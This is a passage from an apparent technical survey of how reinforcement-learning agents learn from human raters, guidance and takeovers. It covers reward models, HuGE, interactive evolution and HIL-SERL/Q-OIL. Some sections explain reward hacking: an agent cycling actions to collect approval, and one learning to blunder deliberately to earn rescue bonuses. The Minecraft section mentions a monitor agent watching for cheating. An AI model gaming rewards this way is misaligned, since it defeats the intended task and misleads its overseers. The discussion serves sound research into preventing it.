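When a second person took over from a failing agent, raters could see the mistake and its correction in the same recording. The takeovers also helped the team find difficult scenarios for later tests.

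### From marks to rewards

The Playhouse team compared moments within the same episode rather than whole episodes. If a rater marked progress between an earlier moment and a later one, the reward model treated the later one as preferred. Whole episodes had too little in common to compare, since each had its own arrangement of rooms and objects, its own conversation and its own tasks. Even two episodes started from the same point would soon have diverged, because the interactions were long.

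In the main text of the Interactive Agents Team's paper, the formula for this has an unusual arrangement of signs. The training procedure in the appendix uses the standard form. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the loss is

- −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if there are only progress marks between them
- −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if there are only regression marks between them
- C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² if there are no marks between them

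U(t) is the utility of the episode up to time t, including everything the solver has seen and everything the players have said. The third line keeps the utility steady while nothing notable happens, and the constant C sets how strongly it does so. The program ignores a pair of moments if there are marks of both kinds between them. Raters do not need perfect timing, because most pairs of moments that straddle an event also straddle a mark placed slightly late.

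Suppose the setter asks the agent to fetch a toy boat. The utility is 0 at the start, rises to 1.0 when the agent picks up the boat, and falls to 0.4 when the agent drops it. Under the model, the chance of preferring "held" to "start" is σ(1.0 − 0), or 0.73, and the chance of preferring "held" to "dropped" is σ(1.0 − 0.4), or 0.65. The program does not compare "start" with "dropped" directly because there is one mark of each kind between them.

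The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

r = U(next) − U(now)

Picking up the boat therefore earns +1.0 and dropping it earns −0.6. Over the episode these add up to 0.4, the final utility minus the initial one. An agent that kept picking up and dropping the boat would gain 0.6 and lose 0.6 each time, as long as the model's utilities stayed the same. Knox and Stone had worried that an agent that added up approval would go back and forth to collect more of it, but an agent rewarded for changes in utility would gain nothing by doing so.

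The reward model also has to recognise whether the agent is doing what the setter asked. To teach it this, the team created artificial failures for about a third of the episodes by replacing the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode. They also tried a model that predicted the raters' marks directly, but it produced weaker agents.

### Practising with a recorded setter

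The agent needed far more practice than live setters could easily provide. The program therefore recreated the house as it was at the start of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored the new attempt. The agent also kept learning by imitating human solvers throughout this stage.

The replayed setter cannot respond to the agent. Suppose the setter asks the agent to put a ball in a box, and there are two balls. The rating guidelines count asking which ball as progress, so the reward model may well reward the question. But the recording continues unchanged, so the agent gets no practice in using an answer. It also practises only the tasks in the recordings.

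As a possible alternative, the team trained another agent to imitate human setters. Solvers that practised with this artificial setter did as well in live sessions as those that practised with recordings, but did worse on a harder test that drew on episodes in which people had deliberately challenged the agent.

### How well it worked

In five-minute live sessions, people judged that the agent trained with the reward model succeeded 89 per cent of the time. This was about 92 per cent of human solvers' success rate, though the Interactive Agents Team also gives the figure as 93. The agent succeeded more often and finished tasks sooner than the imitation agent. On a separate test of 162 recorded scenarios, it also beat an imitation agent more than twice its size, so a larger network alone would not have produced the same improvement. The gains were greater for moving and handling objects than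 for answering questions.

The team then repeated the cycle for one type of task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had people mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They did the same with 66,000 episodes of the new agent's play. DeepMind reports that the success rate rose from 28 per cent for the imitation agent to 57 per cent after the first round and 72 per cent after the second, compared with 61 per cent for people.

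New marks matter because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged. As an agent gets better at building towers, it reaches situations that the imitation agent never did and can fail in new ways. The tower experiment covered two rounds of one task, and the team had not yet worked out how often to collect new judgements or how many they needed.

The raters' focus on individual moments is also a weakness. All marks count equally, and people find it easier to judge an immediate step than its later consequences. The agent may therefore avoid a step that raters often mark as regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. In the duck example, the guidelines list wandering into a room other than the bedroom as regression. If the duck is in the kitchen, a rater who follows the guidelines too literally would penalise the agent for going to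 get it. TAMER also depended on the trainer's foresight, and rewinding the recording helps only if the rater uses it to look further ahead.

### Comparing groups of clips

In most systems that use comparisons, a program chooses which two clips the rater sees. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the rater choose. Their interface arranges all the clips from a round of training in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The rater selects two groups, removes any clips that do not belong and says which group is better. Lines across the chart mark earlier comparisons, as well as suggested new ones where several reward models disagree.

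A single judgement of two groups produces several training pairs. The researchers used as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group, so groups of five and three gave five pairs, and they made sure that every clip appeared at least once. They also tried pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other, which gives 15 pairs for the same groups, but agents trained this way often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

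The choice of comparisons matters because easy ones can teach the wrong behavior. A robot learning to walk falls over in its first attempts. If the rater only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. The rater also needs to say that crawling forward is better than lying still, and the chart makes such examples easier to find.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both interfaces, in varying order. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each interface. The group interface produced 86.7 per cent more preferences. Judged by the task's true reward, 10.8 per cent of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent for single pairs. The group interface also led to a better policy in seven of the ten sessions. The average reward was 1,043 with groups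 and 648 with pairs, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

Each group judgement counts as several preferences, so collecting 86.7 per cent more preferences does not mean that people made 86.7 per cent more decisions. A mistaken group judgement can also cause errors in several pairs. Participants generally found the group tool more useful but harder to operate. The participant who trained the best robot still described the pairwise tool as less mentally demanding and quicker for choosing the better video.

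Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69 per cent improvement in reward across six tasks, but this result comes from simulated raters. These programs used the true reward to choose which groups to compare, which gave them better guidance than a person would have. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairwise comparison was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so part of the benefit seems to come from collecting more preferences. They recommend showing fewer than 200 clips at a time, which limits the method to fairly small collections of behaviour.

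### What newer game agents take from people

*SIMA 2* still uses Playhouse as one of its training environments and keeps its division into setter and solver. For some of the training data, one person watched a commercial game and gave live instructions to another person who was playing it. Other players recorded themselves playing freely and described their actions afterwards. The live instructions link words to actions more clearly, because a description written later may not match what the player had in mind at the time.

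The agent needed this human play. Without training on it, Google's general-purpose Gemini models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks with a keyboard and mouse, even after the researchers had put considerable work into the models' instructions. People also explored the games and suggested tasks for reinforcement learning. They judged single attempts and compared pairs of attempts side by side. Comparisons were practical because many attempts began from a saved point in the game with a fixed instruction, whereas free play in the Playhouse had no common starting point.

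In ASKA, a Viking survival game, Gemini took over the scoring and rated each video from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted its scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings. A score of 50 counted as success. The agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually succeeded on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

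The same reward model supplied both the training signal and these final scores, so part of the increase could reflect the model's errors. A separate test in ASKA gives better evidence of real improvement. When a person gave instructions, an agent trained on tasks and scores from Gemini advanced much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

Other recent agents learn from recorded human play on a larger scale. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained the agent in *NitroGen* on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. A program worked out the players' actions from the videos, and the agent learned to imitate them. When the researchers adapted it to unfamiliar games, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. The people in the videos were not training an agent and gave it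 no feedback on its mistakes.

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. The agent completed the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and also finished an expansion that was not in its training data. Its recurring failures came mainly from problems with memory and with learning from what had just happened, rather than from poor keyboard and mouse control.

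Some agents no longer need people to show them how to play a particular game or to judge their attempts. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four general-purpose agents that defeated the game's final dragon in about 27 hours. People gave them the goal and an existing software library, which the agents used to write programs that controlled their characters. No one assigned roles or strategies, so the agents divided up the work themselves. It is much easier to verify that a dragon is dead than that a cup is "near" someone, so the agents did not need a rater to tell them when they had succeeded. The researchers still had a fifth agent watch for cheating.

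## Guiding where the agent explores

With live approval and reward models, a trainer's mistakes become part of the agent's goal. A trainer can instead influence only where the agent explores. The agent then learns from another source, such as the environment's reward or a record of the places it has reached, so bad advice mostly slows learning. The size of the delay depends on how much the agent relies on the advice.

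### Good and bad advice in a corridor

Imagine a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts at cell 0, where it can only move right, and the goal is cell 10. Everywhere else it can move left or right. Let p be its chance of moving right, and let dᵢ be the average number of moves it needs to get from cell i to cell i + 1 for the first time. From cell 0 this takes one move, so d₀ = 1. From a later cell, the agent makes one move, and with probability 1 − p that move takes it back a cell. It then has to return to cell i and try again:

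dᵢ = 1 + (1 − p)(dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ), so dᵢ = (1 + (1 − p)dᵢ₋₁) / p

The sum of d₀ to d₉ is the average length of the whole journey. An agent that moves at random has p = 0.5, so dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + 2. On average, the ten advances take 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 moves, or 100 in total.

Now a trainer points left or right at every step, and the agent always obeys. If the trainer is right 75 per cent of the time, the journey takes 18.5 moves on average. If the trainer is right 25 per cent of the time, the formula becomes dᵢ = 3dᵢ₋₁ + 4, so each advance takes more than three times as long as the one before. The last advance takes an average of 59,047 moves, and the whole journey takes 88,552.

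If the agent instead follows the trainer on half of its steps and moves at random on the rest, its chance of moving right is 0.625 with the good trainer and 0.375 with the bad one.

| | Trainer right 75% of the time | Trainer right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the advice | 18.5 moves | 88,552 moves |
| Follow it on half the steps | 32.5 moves | about 1,193 moves |
| Ignore it | 100 moves | 100 moves |

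Compared with full trust, partial trust takes 14 more moves when the advice is good and over 87,000 fewer when it is bad. An agent that did not know whether its trainer was good or bad would do better on average with full trust only if fewer than about one trainer in 6,200 were bad. If more than about one in 17 were bad, the agent would do better to ignore all trainers.

### Novelty and direction

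An agent without a trainer can still explore better than by taking random steps if it looks for things it has not seen before. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can mislead a search. In a maze, a dead end may be close to the goal in a straight line, so an agent rewarded for closeness goes in and stays there. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the novelty of an attempt can be the average distance from its end point to the 15 nearest end points so far.

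Woolley and Stanley (2013) repeated the comparison in two mazes in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal produced a solution in only 4 of 30 runs. Novelty search needed an average of 33,320 trials to solve it.

Novelty search can waste effort because it favors unexplored places whether or not they lead to the goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with nine connected rooms. The agent starts in the middle room, and the goal is in the room above. An agent that seeks new places reaches the goal only after visiting all the other rooms. An agent given a little human advice about direction reaches it much sooner.

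Torne's group made guiding exploration the trainer's only job. Other forms of training guide exploration as a side effect. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, live feedback made agents explore faster early in training. A trainer who takes over the controls can also lead the agent somewhere new.

### Human Guided Exploration

A reward normally defines which behaviour is best and steers the agent while it looks for that behaviour. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) uses human judgement only for the steering.

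A person sees a picture of the goal and pictures of two situations the agent has already reached, and either clicks on the one nearer to the goal or answers "I don't know". They do not have to know how to reach the goal, and they can answer whenever they like because training continues in the meantime.

A network learns a nearness score N(s, g) for situation s and goal g from these answers, using the Bradley-Terry model with nearness in place of utility.

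The paper's training equation gives nearer situations higher scores, while its text and its second equation treat the score as a distance. If a higher score always means nearer, the program chooses a situation to return to with probability

P(s) = e^(αN(s, g)) / Σ e^(αN(s′, g))

where the sum covers all the situations reached so far. The number α, which Torne and colleagues call the temperature, sets how much the program trusts the scores. Suppose three situations have scores of 0, 1 and 2. With α at 0, each has a one-in-three chance. With α at 1, the chances are about 9, 24 and 67 per cent. With α at 5, the program picks the top one more than 99 per cent of the time. In physics a higher temperature means more randomness, but a higher α means less.

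The agent then uses its current policy to travel to the chosen situation. It stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, then explores at random from there. Any new situations it finds join the list for people to compare, so the explored area grows mainly in the direction people favour.

The policy learns from the agent's journeys through hindsight relabelling. If the agent sets out for cell 10 of the corridor and ends at cell 6, its journey is still an example of how to reach 6. The program relabels 6 as the goal and trains the policy to predict each action from the agent's situation and a place it later reached. This step doesn't use people's answers. If people all wrongly prefer some corner of the room, the agent will spend a lot of time there and become good at getting to that corner, but it will still head for the real goal when asked, provided it has learned the way.

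### Tests with programs, volunteers and a robot

In most of the tests, programs made the comparisons in place of people. The six simulated tasks were getting through two mazes, pushing a puck around walls, opening three parts of a kitchen in order, stacking three blocks and building a small castle from four. In block stacking, HuGE's average final distance from the goal was 0.0 on the task's scale, compared with 6.5 for an agent that learned a reward from comparisons, as in the work of Christiano's group. A conventional agent with a detailed reward did about as well as HuGE in the mazes but failed at both building tasks. The researchers tested a novelty-seeking agent only in the smaller maze, so there is little evidence on how much better guided exploration is than seeking novelty.

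Asking people more often reduced the practice the agent needed but increased the total number of answers people had to give. Five comparisons per round worked about as well as 20 or 100, but a single one worked much worse. Learning a nearness score required 40 to 59 per cent fewer answers than an older method that returned only to the situations people had picked.

For the kitchen task, 109 volunteers in 13 countries, who were acquaintances of the project's collaborators, spent about two minutes each making comparisons. The agent learned better from their 2,678 answers than from the program's answers or from 1,670 answers given by four people. Torne and colleagues conclude that a wider variety of trainers does no harm. But the larger group also gave 60 per cent more answers, so the result does not show that variety helps.

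In the last test, a real robot arm learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons from one person, over 20 hours of training according to the main text and 30 according to the appendix. It learned to draw the letter U with 150 comparisons in six hours. For both tasks, the researchers first gave it five imperfect demonstrations. These trained the nearness score as well as the policy, because later moments in a demonstration are usually nearer to the goal. A drawing took 12 steps, so one demonstration contains up to 78 pairs of earlier and later moments, and five contain up to 390. The person's 150 comparisons may therefore have provided less of the guidance than the demonstrations did.

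### When the advice is consistently wrong

Torne and colleagues say their policy learns "unbiased" paths to every goal the agent has visited, and that wrong or missing feedback only slows the search. They tested this by adding random errors to the comparisons. With large errors, the nearness score had three peaks, only one of which was at the goal. The agent explored around all three and still learned to reach the goal. If the score had been its reward, it could have settled at either false peak.

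Random errors are easier to handle than mistakes people share, because they point in different directions and partly cancel out. In the smaller maze, for example, the agent starts in the bottom right room and the goal is in the room directly above, but the only route goes through the two rooms on the left. People who judge by straight-line distance would keep sending the agent back to the wall below the goal.

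Suppose that in the corridor the trainer is right 75 per cent of the time in every cell except cell 5, where the trainer always wrongly advises going left. An agent that always obeys never gets past cell 5, although most of the advice it receives is good. An agent that follows the advice on half of its steps gets through in about 58 moves on average, because its random moves take it past cell 5.

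HuGE has a similar safeguard, because every situation the agent has reached keeps some chance of being the next starting point. With α at 5 in the example above, though, the lowest-scoring situation has a chance of only about 1 in 22,000. If the way to the goal starts there, the agent may not find it in any practical amount of time, and the policy cannot learn a path the agent has never taken. The claim of unbiased learning therefore applies only to the places the agent has reached, and the advice affects which places it reaches.

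Hindsight relabelling also copies detours. If the agent wanders from cell 3 to cell 2, back to 3 and on to 4, the record includes the step left in a route to cell 4 that works but is slow.

### Less trust as the agent improves

An agent can also adjust its trust as it learns. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, let a trainer tell the agent to increase or decrease an action, such as the thrust of an engine. The agent keeps ten versions of its policy and treats their disagreement as a measure of its own uncertainty. As a fraction of the full range of the action, the size of the correction is

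0.25 + 0.5 × V / (V + F)

where V is the variance between the versions and F is the assumed variance of the trainer's feedback. If the versions disagree widely, one press moves the action by up to three quarters of its range, which lets an agent that is badly wrong try something quite different. As they come to agree, the correction shrinks towards a quarter. It never falls below that, partly because trainers get frustrated when their feedback has no visible effect. Scholten and colleagues set F at 10⁻⁸, so corrections remain close to the maximum until the ten versions are nearly identical.

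The environment's reward still determines what the agent learns. A second network learns to predict the corrected actions, but the agent uses a predicted action only when its estimated value is higher than that of the action the policy chose. In three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, agents trained with these corrections learned faster and performed better in the end. Unlike HuGE, the method needs an environment that already supplies a reward.

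### Picbreeder and interactive evolution

HuGE needs a picture of the goal, but sometimes nobody knows the goal in advance. In interactive evolution, a program produces variations, a person selects the ones they find interesting, and the program varies those again. The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues present it as a way to search when quality is subjective or hard to define formally.

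Each Picbreeder image came from a small neural network that calculated the colour of every point. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program changed their networks at random to make the next 15. Users could publish a result, and others could continue from it. People found a recognisable skull after 74 generations and a butterfly after 90, although nobody had set out to make either.

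In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to find such images again with the same algorithm, but rewarded similarity to the finished picture. Twenty attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce the skull. They argue that this happened because the intermediate images often look nothing like the final one, so a program that rewards resemblance discards them. For example, one line of published images led from a face to an eye, then a frog and finally a car.

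This comparison is somewhat unfair to the automated search. Picbreeder's users could stop at any image they liked, while the program had to reproduce one particular picture. A new group of users would probably not have arrived at the same skull either. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can reproduce the images well using a network of fixed design. But *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the resulting skull network is organised differently from the one people evolved. Changing a single connection in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained network tended to wreck the image.

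Human patience limits this approach. People using interactive evolution typically tire after 10 to 20 generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of Picbreeder's sessions lasted no more than 11 generations. Users could get further together because each could start from someone else's published image.

Woolley and Stanley's 2013 experiment used novelty search for the tedious part of exploration. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms looked at the paths of 12 simulated robots in a maze and picked the promising ones. They could then ask for ordinary variations, a batch of new behaviours from novelty search, or automatic optimisation towards the goal. In the harder maze, they needed an average of 7,481 trials, less than a quarter of what novelty search needed alone. This took them 32 choices and under seven minutes.

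The participants could see the whole maze, but the robots could not. To check how much this mattered, the researchers gave an automatic search rewards for passing markers along the correct route, and it still needed 26,954 trials. People apparently noticed things that the markers did not capture, such as whether a robot moved smoothly or in pointless loops. Mazes are easy to judge by eye, though, and people's advantage may be smaller in tasks that are not.

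Another remedy for fatigue is to make the search space smaller. Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, used an image generator that could draw only one kind of thing, such as shoes or faces, so almost every variation was a plausible picture. Many of their 16 volunteers came close to a target shoe within a few generations, but with faces they usually matched only a few features. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, showed the user only four floor plans at a time and searched for more near the user's choice. The plans matched the user's preferences better but covered less of the full range of designs. The users were simulated by programs with fixed preferences, so the test gives no evidence about fatigue.

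### Models as judges of what to explore

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can make thousands of such choices without the fatigue a person would feel. In *GoalLadder*, Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) gave a model a written goal such as "open the drawer" and asked which of two images was closer to achieving it. People answer a similar question in HuGE. The GoalLadder program turns the answers into ratings like those in chess, so one wrong answer has little effect. Across seven simulated tasks, the agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for the best rival method that used a model's judgements.

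Unlike HuGE, GoalLadder uses the answers to set the agent's reward. The top-rated image becomes the target, and the agent receives more reward the closer it gets. Ratings average out occasional mistakes, but if the model consistently picks the wrong image, the agent learns to reproduce that image. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) also bases the reward on a model's judgement, by having the model write a short scoring program. With this method, a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to avoid the south learned to go only north.

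Other systems use models only to guide exploration. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) prompts a model to choose which earlier situation looks promising enough to return to. Older versions of the method chose at random, by novelty or by hand-written rules. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) argues that "promising" is poorly defined in that prompt. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, Lee, Ekpo and Liu (2025) had a model propose new arrangements of objects for a robot to try. Policies trained on the data the robot collected did about as well as, or better than, those trained on human demonstrations.

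When there is no set goal, the model needs a sense of what people find interesting. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, measured this in mathematics, using theorems that mathematicians had marked as main results, put on lists or given names. A language model that saw only the theorems' statements ranked such a theorem above another from the same field in 76 to 81 per cent of pairs. A simple formula based on features such as the length of the statement and proof did so in 78 to 83 per cent, and the two combined did so in 81 to 87 per cent.

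Tastes were also largely shared. A single set of weights for these features kept 91 to 99 per cent of the formula's advantage over chance for each of the three ways of singling out theorems. Individual authors had stable preferences, but these were small by comparison. People had already thought all of these theorems worth writing down, and Gangloff did not test whether the model could guide a search for new ones.

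Earle and colleagues tested a longer chain of choices by replacing Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, in runs of 2,000 sessions each. In the standard set-up, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the images matched everyday objects almost as well as the human collection did. Their subjects were less varied, however, scoring 0.696 for variety, compared with 0.730 for the human collection and 0.692 for random clicking. The models kept returning to favourites and published dozens of near-copies. A preview version of the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse and especially favoured mushroom-like shapes.

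Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones raised the variety score to 0.717 without making the objects less recognisable by the researchers' measure. As in the corridor, some random steps helped the search leave places its guide kept sending it to. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.734, slightly above the human score, but made 10 to 20 per cent of the images unreadable patterns.

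The researchers also instructed the models to make images that looked like familiar objects, whereas Picbreeder's original users could follow whatever interested them. When the models could choose when to stop, they published almost immediately, so the researchers made every session last 20 generations.

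## Taking over the controls

When a trainer guides exploration, the agent still has to work out how to act. When the trainer takes over, the agent gets an example of how to get out of the trouble it is in. It is not obvious what the agent should learn from the example, because people often take over late, hesitate, or solve the problem in a way that does not suit the agent.

### Why copying an expert fails

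The simplest way for an agent to learn from a person at the controls is to imitate recordings of them doing the task. The agent may predict the person's actions very well and still fail, because its small errors lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how these errors add up. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in a situation the expert would meet, and T the number of steps in the task. If the policy cannot recover from an error during the episode, the average number of wrong steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. For example, if ε is 0.001, a policy that never recovers takes about 5 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. For a policy that recovers at once, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2.

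Ross and colleagues saw this happen in Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy that imitated it often got stuck right against an obstacle. More recordings did not help, because the expert never got stuck and so no recording showed how to get free.

Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner make its own mistakes. The policy first trains on the expert's play. It then plays on its own, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the policy reaches. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats. The number of mistakes then grows roughly with T instead of T², as long as the expert can recover quickly from the learner's errors. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, after 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy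 no longer fell off the track. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps did not improve with more laps.

It is awkward to give the right action without being in control. A driver would have to turn a steering wheel while the car did something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, warn that this can be unsafe and that people are likely to choose worse actions because the controls seem to lag. In HG-DAgger, the human watches and takes control when they think it necessary, and the policy learns from those corrections. The method did better than DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving.

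Both methods still train the policy to copy the expert. If the expert is slow or clumsy, the policy learns to be slow or clumsy too, and it has no way to find a better approach.

### Surpassing the corrector

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used takeovers in reinforcement learning instead. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains real robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card or fitting a timing belt. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure, then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. A network trained on the success and failure examples recognises when the task is complete and supplies a sparse reward. During training, the operator watches the robot and can take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the robot's hand in three dimensions.

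The program keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for what happens during training. Human corrections go into both, while the agent's own steps go only into the training store. Each update draws equally from the two stores, so human actions carry extra weight.

The program uses the corrections to estimate action values, as it would any other experience. The policy learns to choose actions with high values, so it does not have to copy the corrections. Because later rewards count for less, an agent that finds a quicker way than its trainer's will adopt it.

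HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. The imitation policies, most of them trained with HG-DAgger on a similar number of takeovers, averaged 49.7 per cent. HIL-SERL took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. During HIL-SERL training, the operator took over less often and for shorter periods, and eventually not at all. With HG-DAgger, the operator had to keep taking over.

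To test whether the corrections were necessary, Luo and colleagues replaced them with more demonstrations, for a total of 200. Success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard panel. The robot still learned to flip an object in a pan successfully every time, a movement too fast for a person to correct usefully.

They also warn against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task for the robot. Early in training, this makes the agent overestimate action values, because a situation from which the human always succeeds looks promising even if the agent cannot yet succeed from there.

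Other groups have not matched the perfect scores. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured HIL-SERL at 98 per cent for pressing a bell, 36 per cent for pushing a ball and 16 per cent for moving a sandbag. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) got 85 per cent for inserting a memory module and an average of 81 per cent over five tasks. Both groups were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods, but the results suggest its success depends a good deal on the task, the training time and the operator.

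### When and how people step in

Researchers often test these methods with simulated trainers, many of which step in after a single bad action. Some methods also assume that the corrections are nearly perfect. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

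For each task, the researchers trained a separate reference agent and used its value estimates to grade the actions of both the robot and the people. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. People apparently tolerated individual mistakes and took over when the robot was not making progress.

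The instructions may partly explain this. According to the study's protocol, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the researchers may have told them to do so.

The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. After a human's action in a takeover, the robot would need on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best available action. In demonstrations, it would need 1.91 times as many. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. People may do worse in takeovers because they start from an awkward position they did not choose.

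Corrections also tended to follow a different strategy from the one the agent finally learned. A person might grip an object from the left while the agent was learning to grip it from the right. Either grip works, but a policy that averaged the two could send the gripper straight into the object.

This also makes the corrections harder to grade. The reference agent estimates how well it would do itself after the human's action. An action that begins a good plan may get too low a grade if the reference agent would not continue that plan, so these figures could somewhat understate the quality of people's corrections.

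Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their findings into a simple model of when people intervene:

P(takeover) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the value of a situation, the total future reward expected from it, and k is how many steps the model looks back. The best fit had k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377, so a takeover becomes more likely when the value has dropped by more than 0.158 over nine steps. This is a substantial setback, since success is worth 1, and the fitted model predicts takeovers more when the agent loses progress than when it only stops making progress.

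On data set aside for testing, the model based on recent progress identified 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A model that reacts to single bad actions identified 45 per cent, and 11 per cent of its flags were correct. Guessing at random, as often as people intervened, scored about 8 per cent on both measures. Recent progress therefore predicts interventions better than single bad actions do, but it leaves most of their timing unexplained.

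The model was more successful at its main purpose, predicting which learning methods would work with real people. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the methods ranked in the same order of final success with the simulated trainer as with the people. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But with only four people, the human ranking is itself uncertain, and two of the six methods were versions of the researchers' own.

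### Why Q-OIL needs two critics

Q-OIL gives a small bonus to every step the human takes during an intervention, because even a clumsy correction can be useful guidance. The bonus encourages the agent to try similar actions, but the agent may also learn to value the mistakes that prompt the human to intervene.

Suppose a robot knocks over a part it should have picked up, and a person takes over and receives a bonus of 1 for the rescue. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the task's own reward is too far away to affect either step. A single critic, the network that estimates action values, would learn

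Q(rescue) = 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

Q(blunder) = 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

The blunder brings no reward itself, but its action value includes the discounted bonus that follows. A careful action that leads to success 20 steps later, with a reward of 1, has a value of only 0.82. The agent would therefore learn to knock the part over and wait for help.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task's reward alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

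Q_opt(s, a) = r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task's reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the agent's next action. The rescue still has a value of 1, because its own bonus counts. The blunder has a value of 0 + 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, because the task critic's estimate excludes the bonus that comes next. The policy follows the optimistic critic, so it shifts towards the rescue but not towards the blunder.

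The bonus in most of the experiments was 0.025, but with a single critic, the bonuses from a 40-step takeover would add about 0.83 to the value at its start. In simulations, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one critic got worse as the bonus increased. The bonus matters less as people intervene less often and their corrections become a smaller share of the stored experience. Q-OIL also trains the policy to copy the corrections, but only weakly.

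Q-OIL did better than the other methods on both simulated tasks when four people supervised. One operator then used it to train a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with other methods, and the operator had to do almost 30 per cent less work. Each success rate comes from only 10 to 20 test attempts.

The advantage also depends on how good the corrections are. HG-DAgger was competitive when a simulated trainer gave perfect corrections. How Q-OIL would do with novices is unclear, since the participants in the main study already knew how to operate a robot remotely.

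### Five ways to interpret a takeover

When a robot is pushing a plug against the rim of a socket, a person might take over, hesitate, pull the plug back and line it up. The agent can learn quite different things from those few seconds, depending on the training method. HG-DAgger trains it to copy the person's actions, while Q-OIL uses them as a hint about what to try. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeover as evidence that the robot had just done something bad. OHP-RL treats the takeover as a preference for the human's action over the robot's, and *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics company XPENG, treats it as a mixture of good and bad data.

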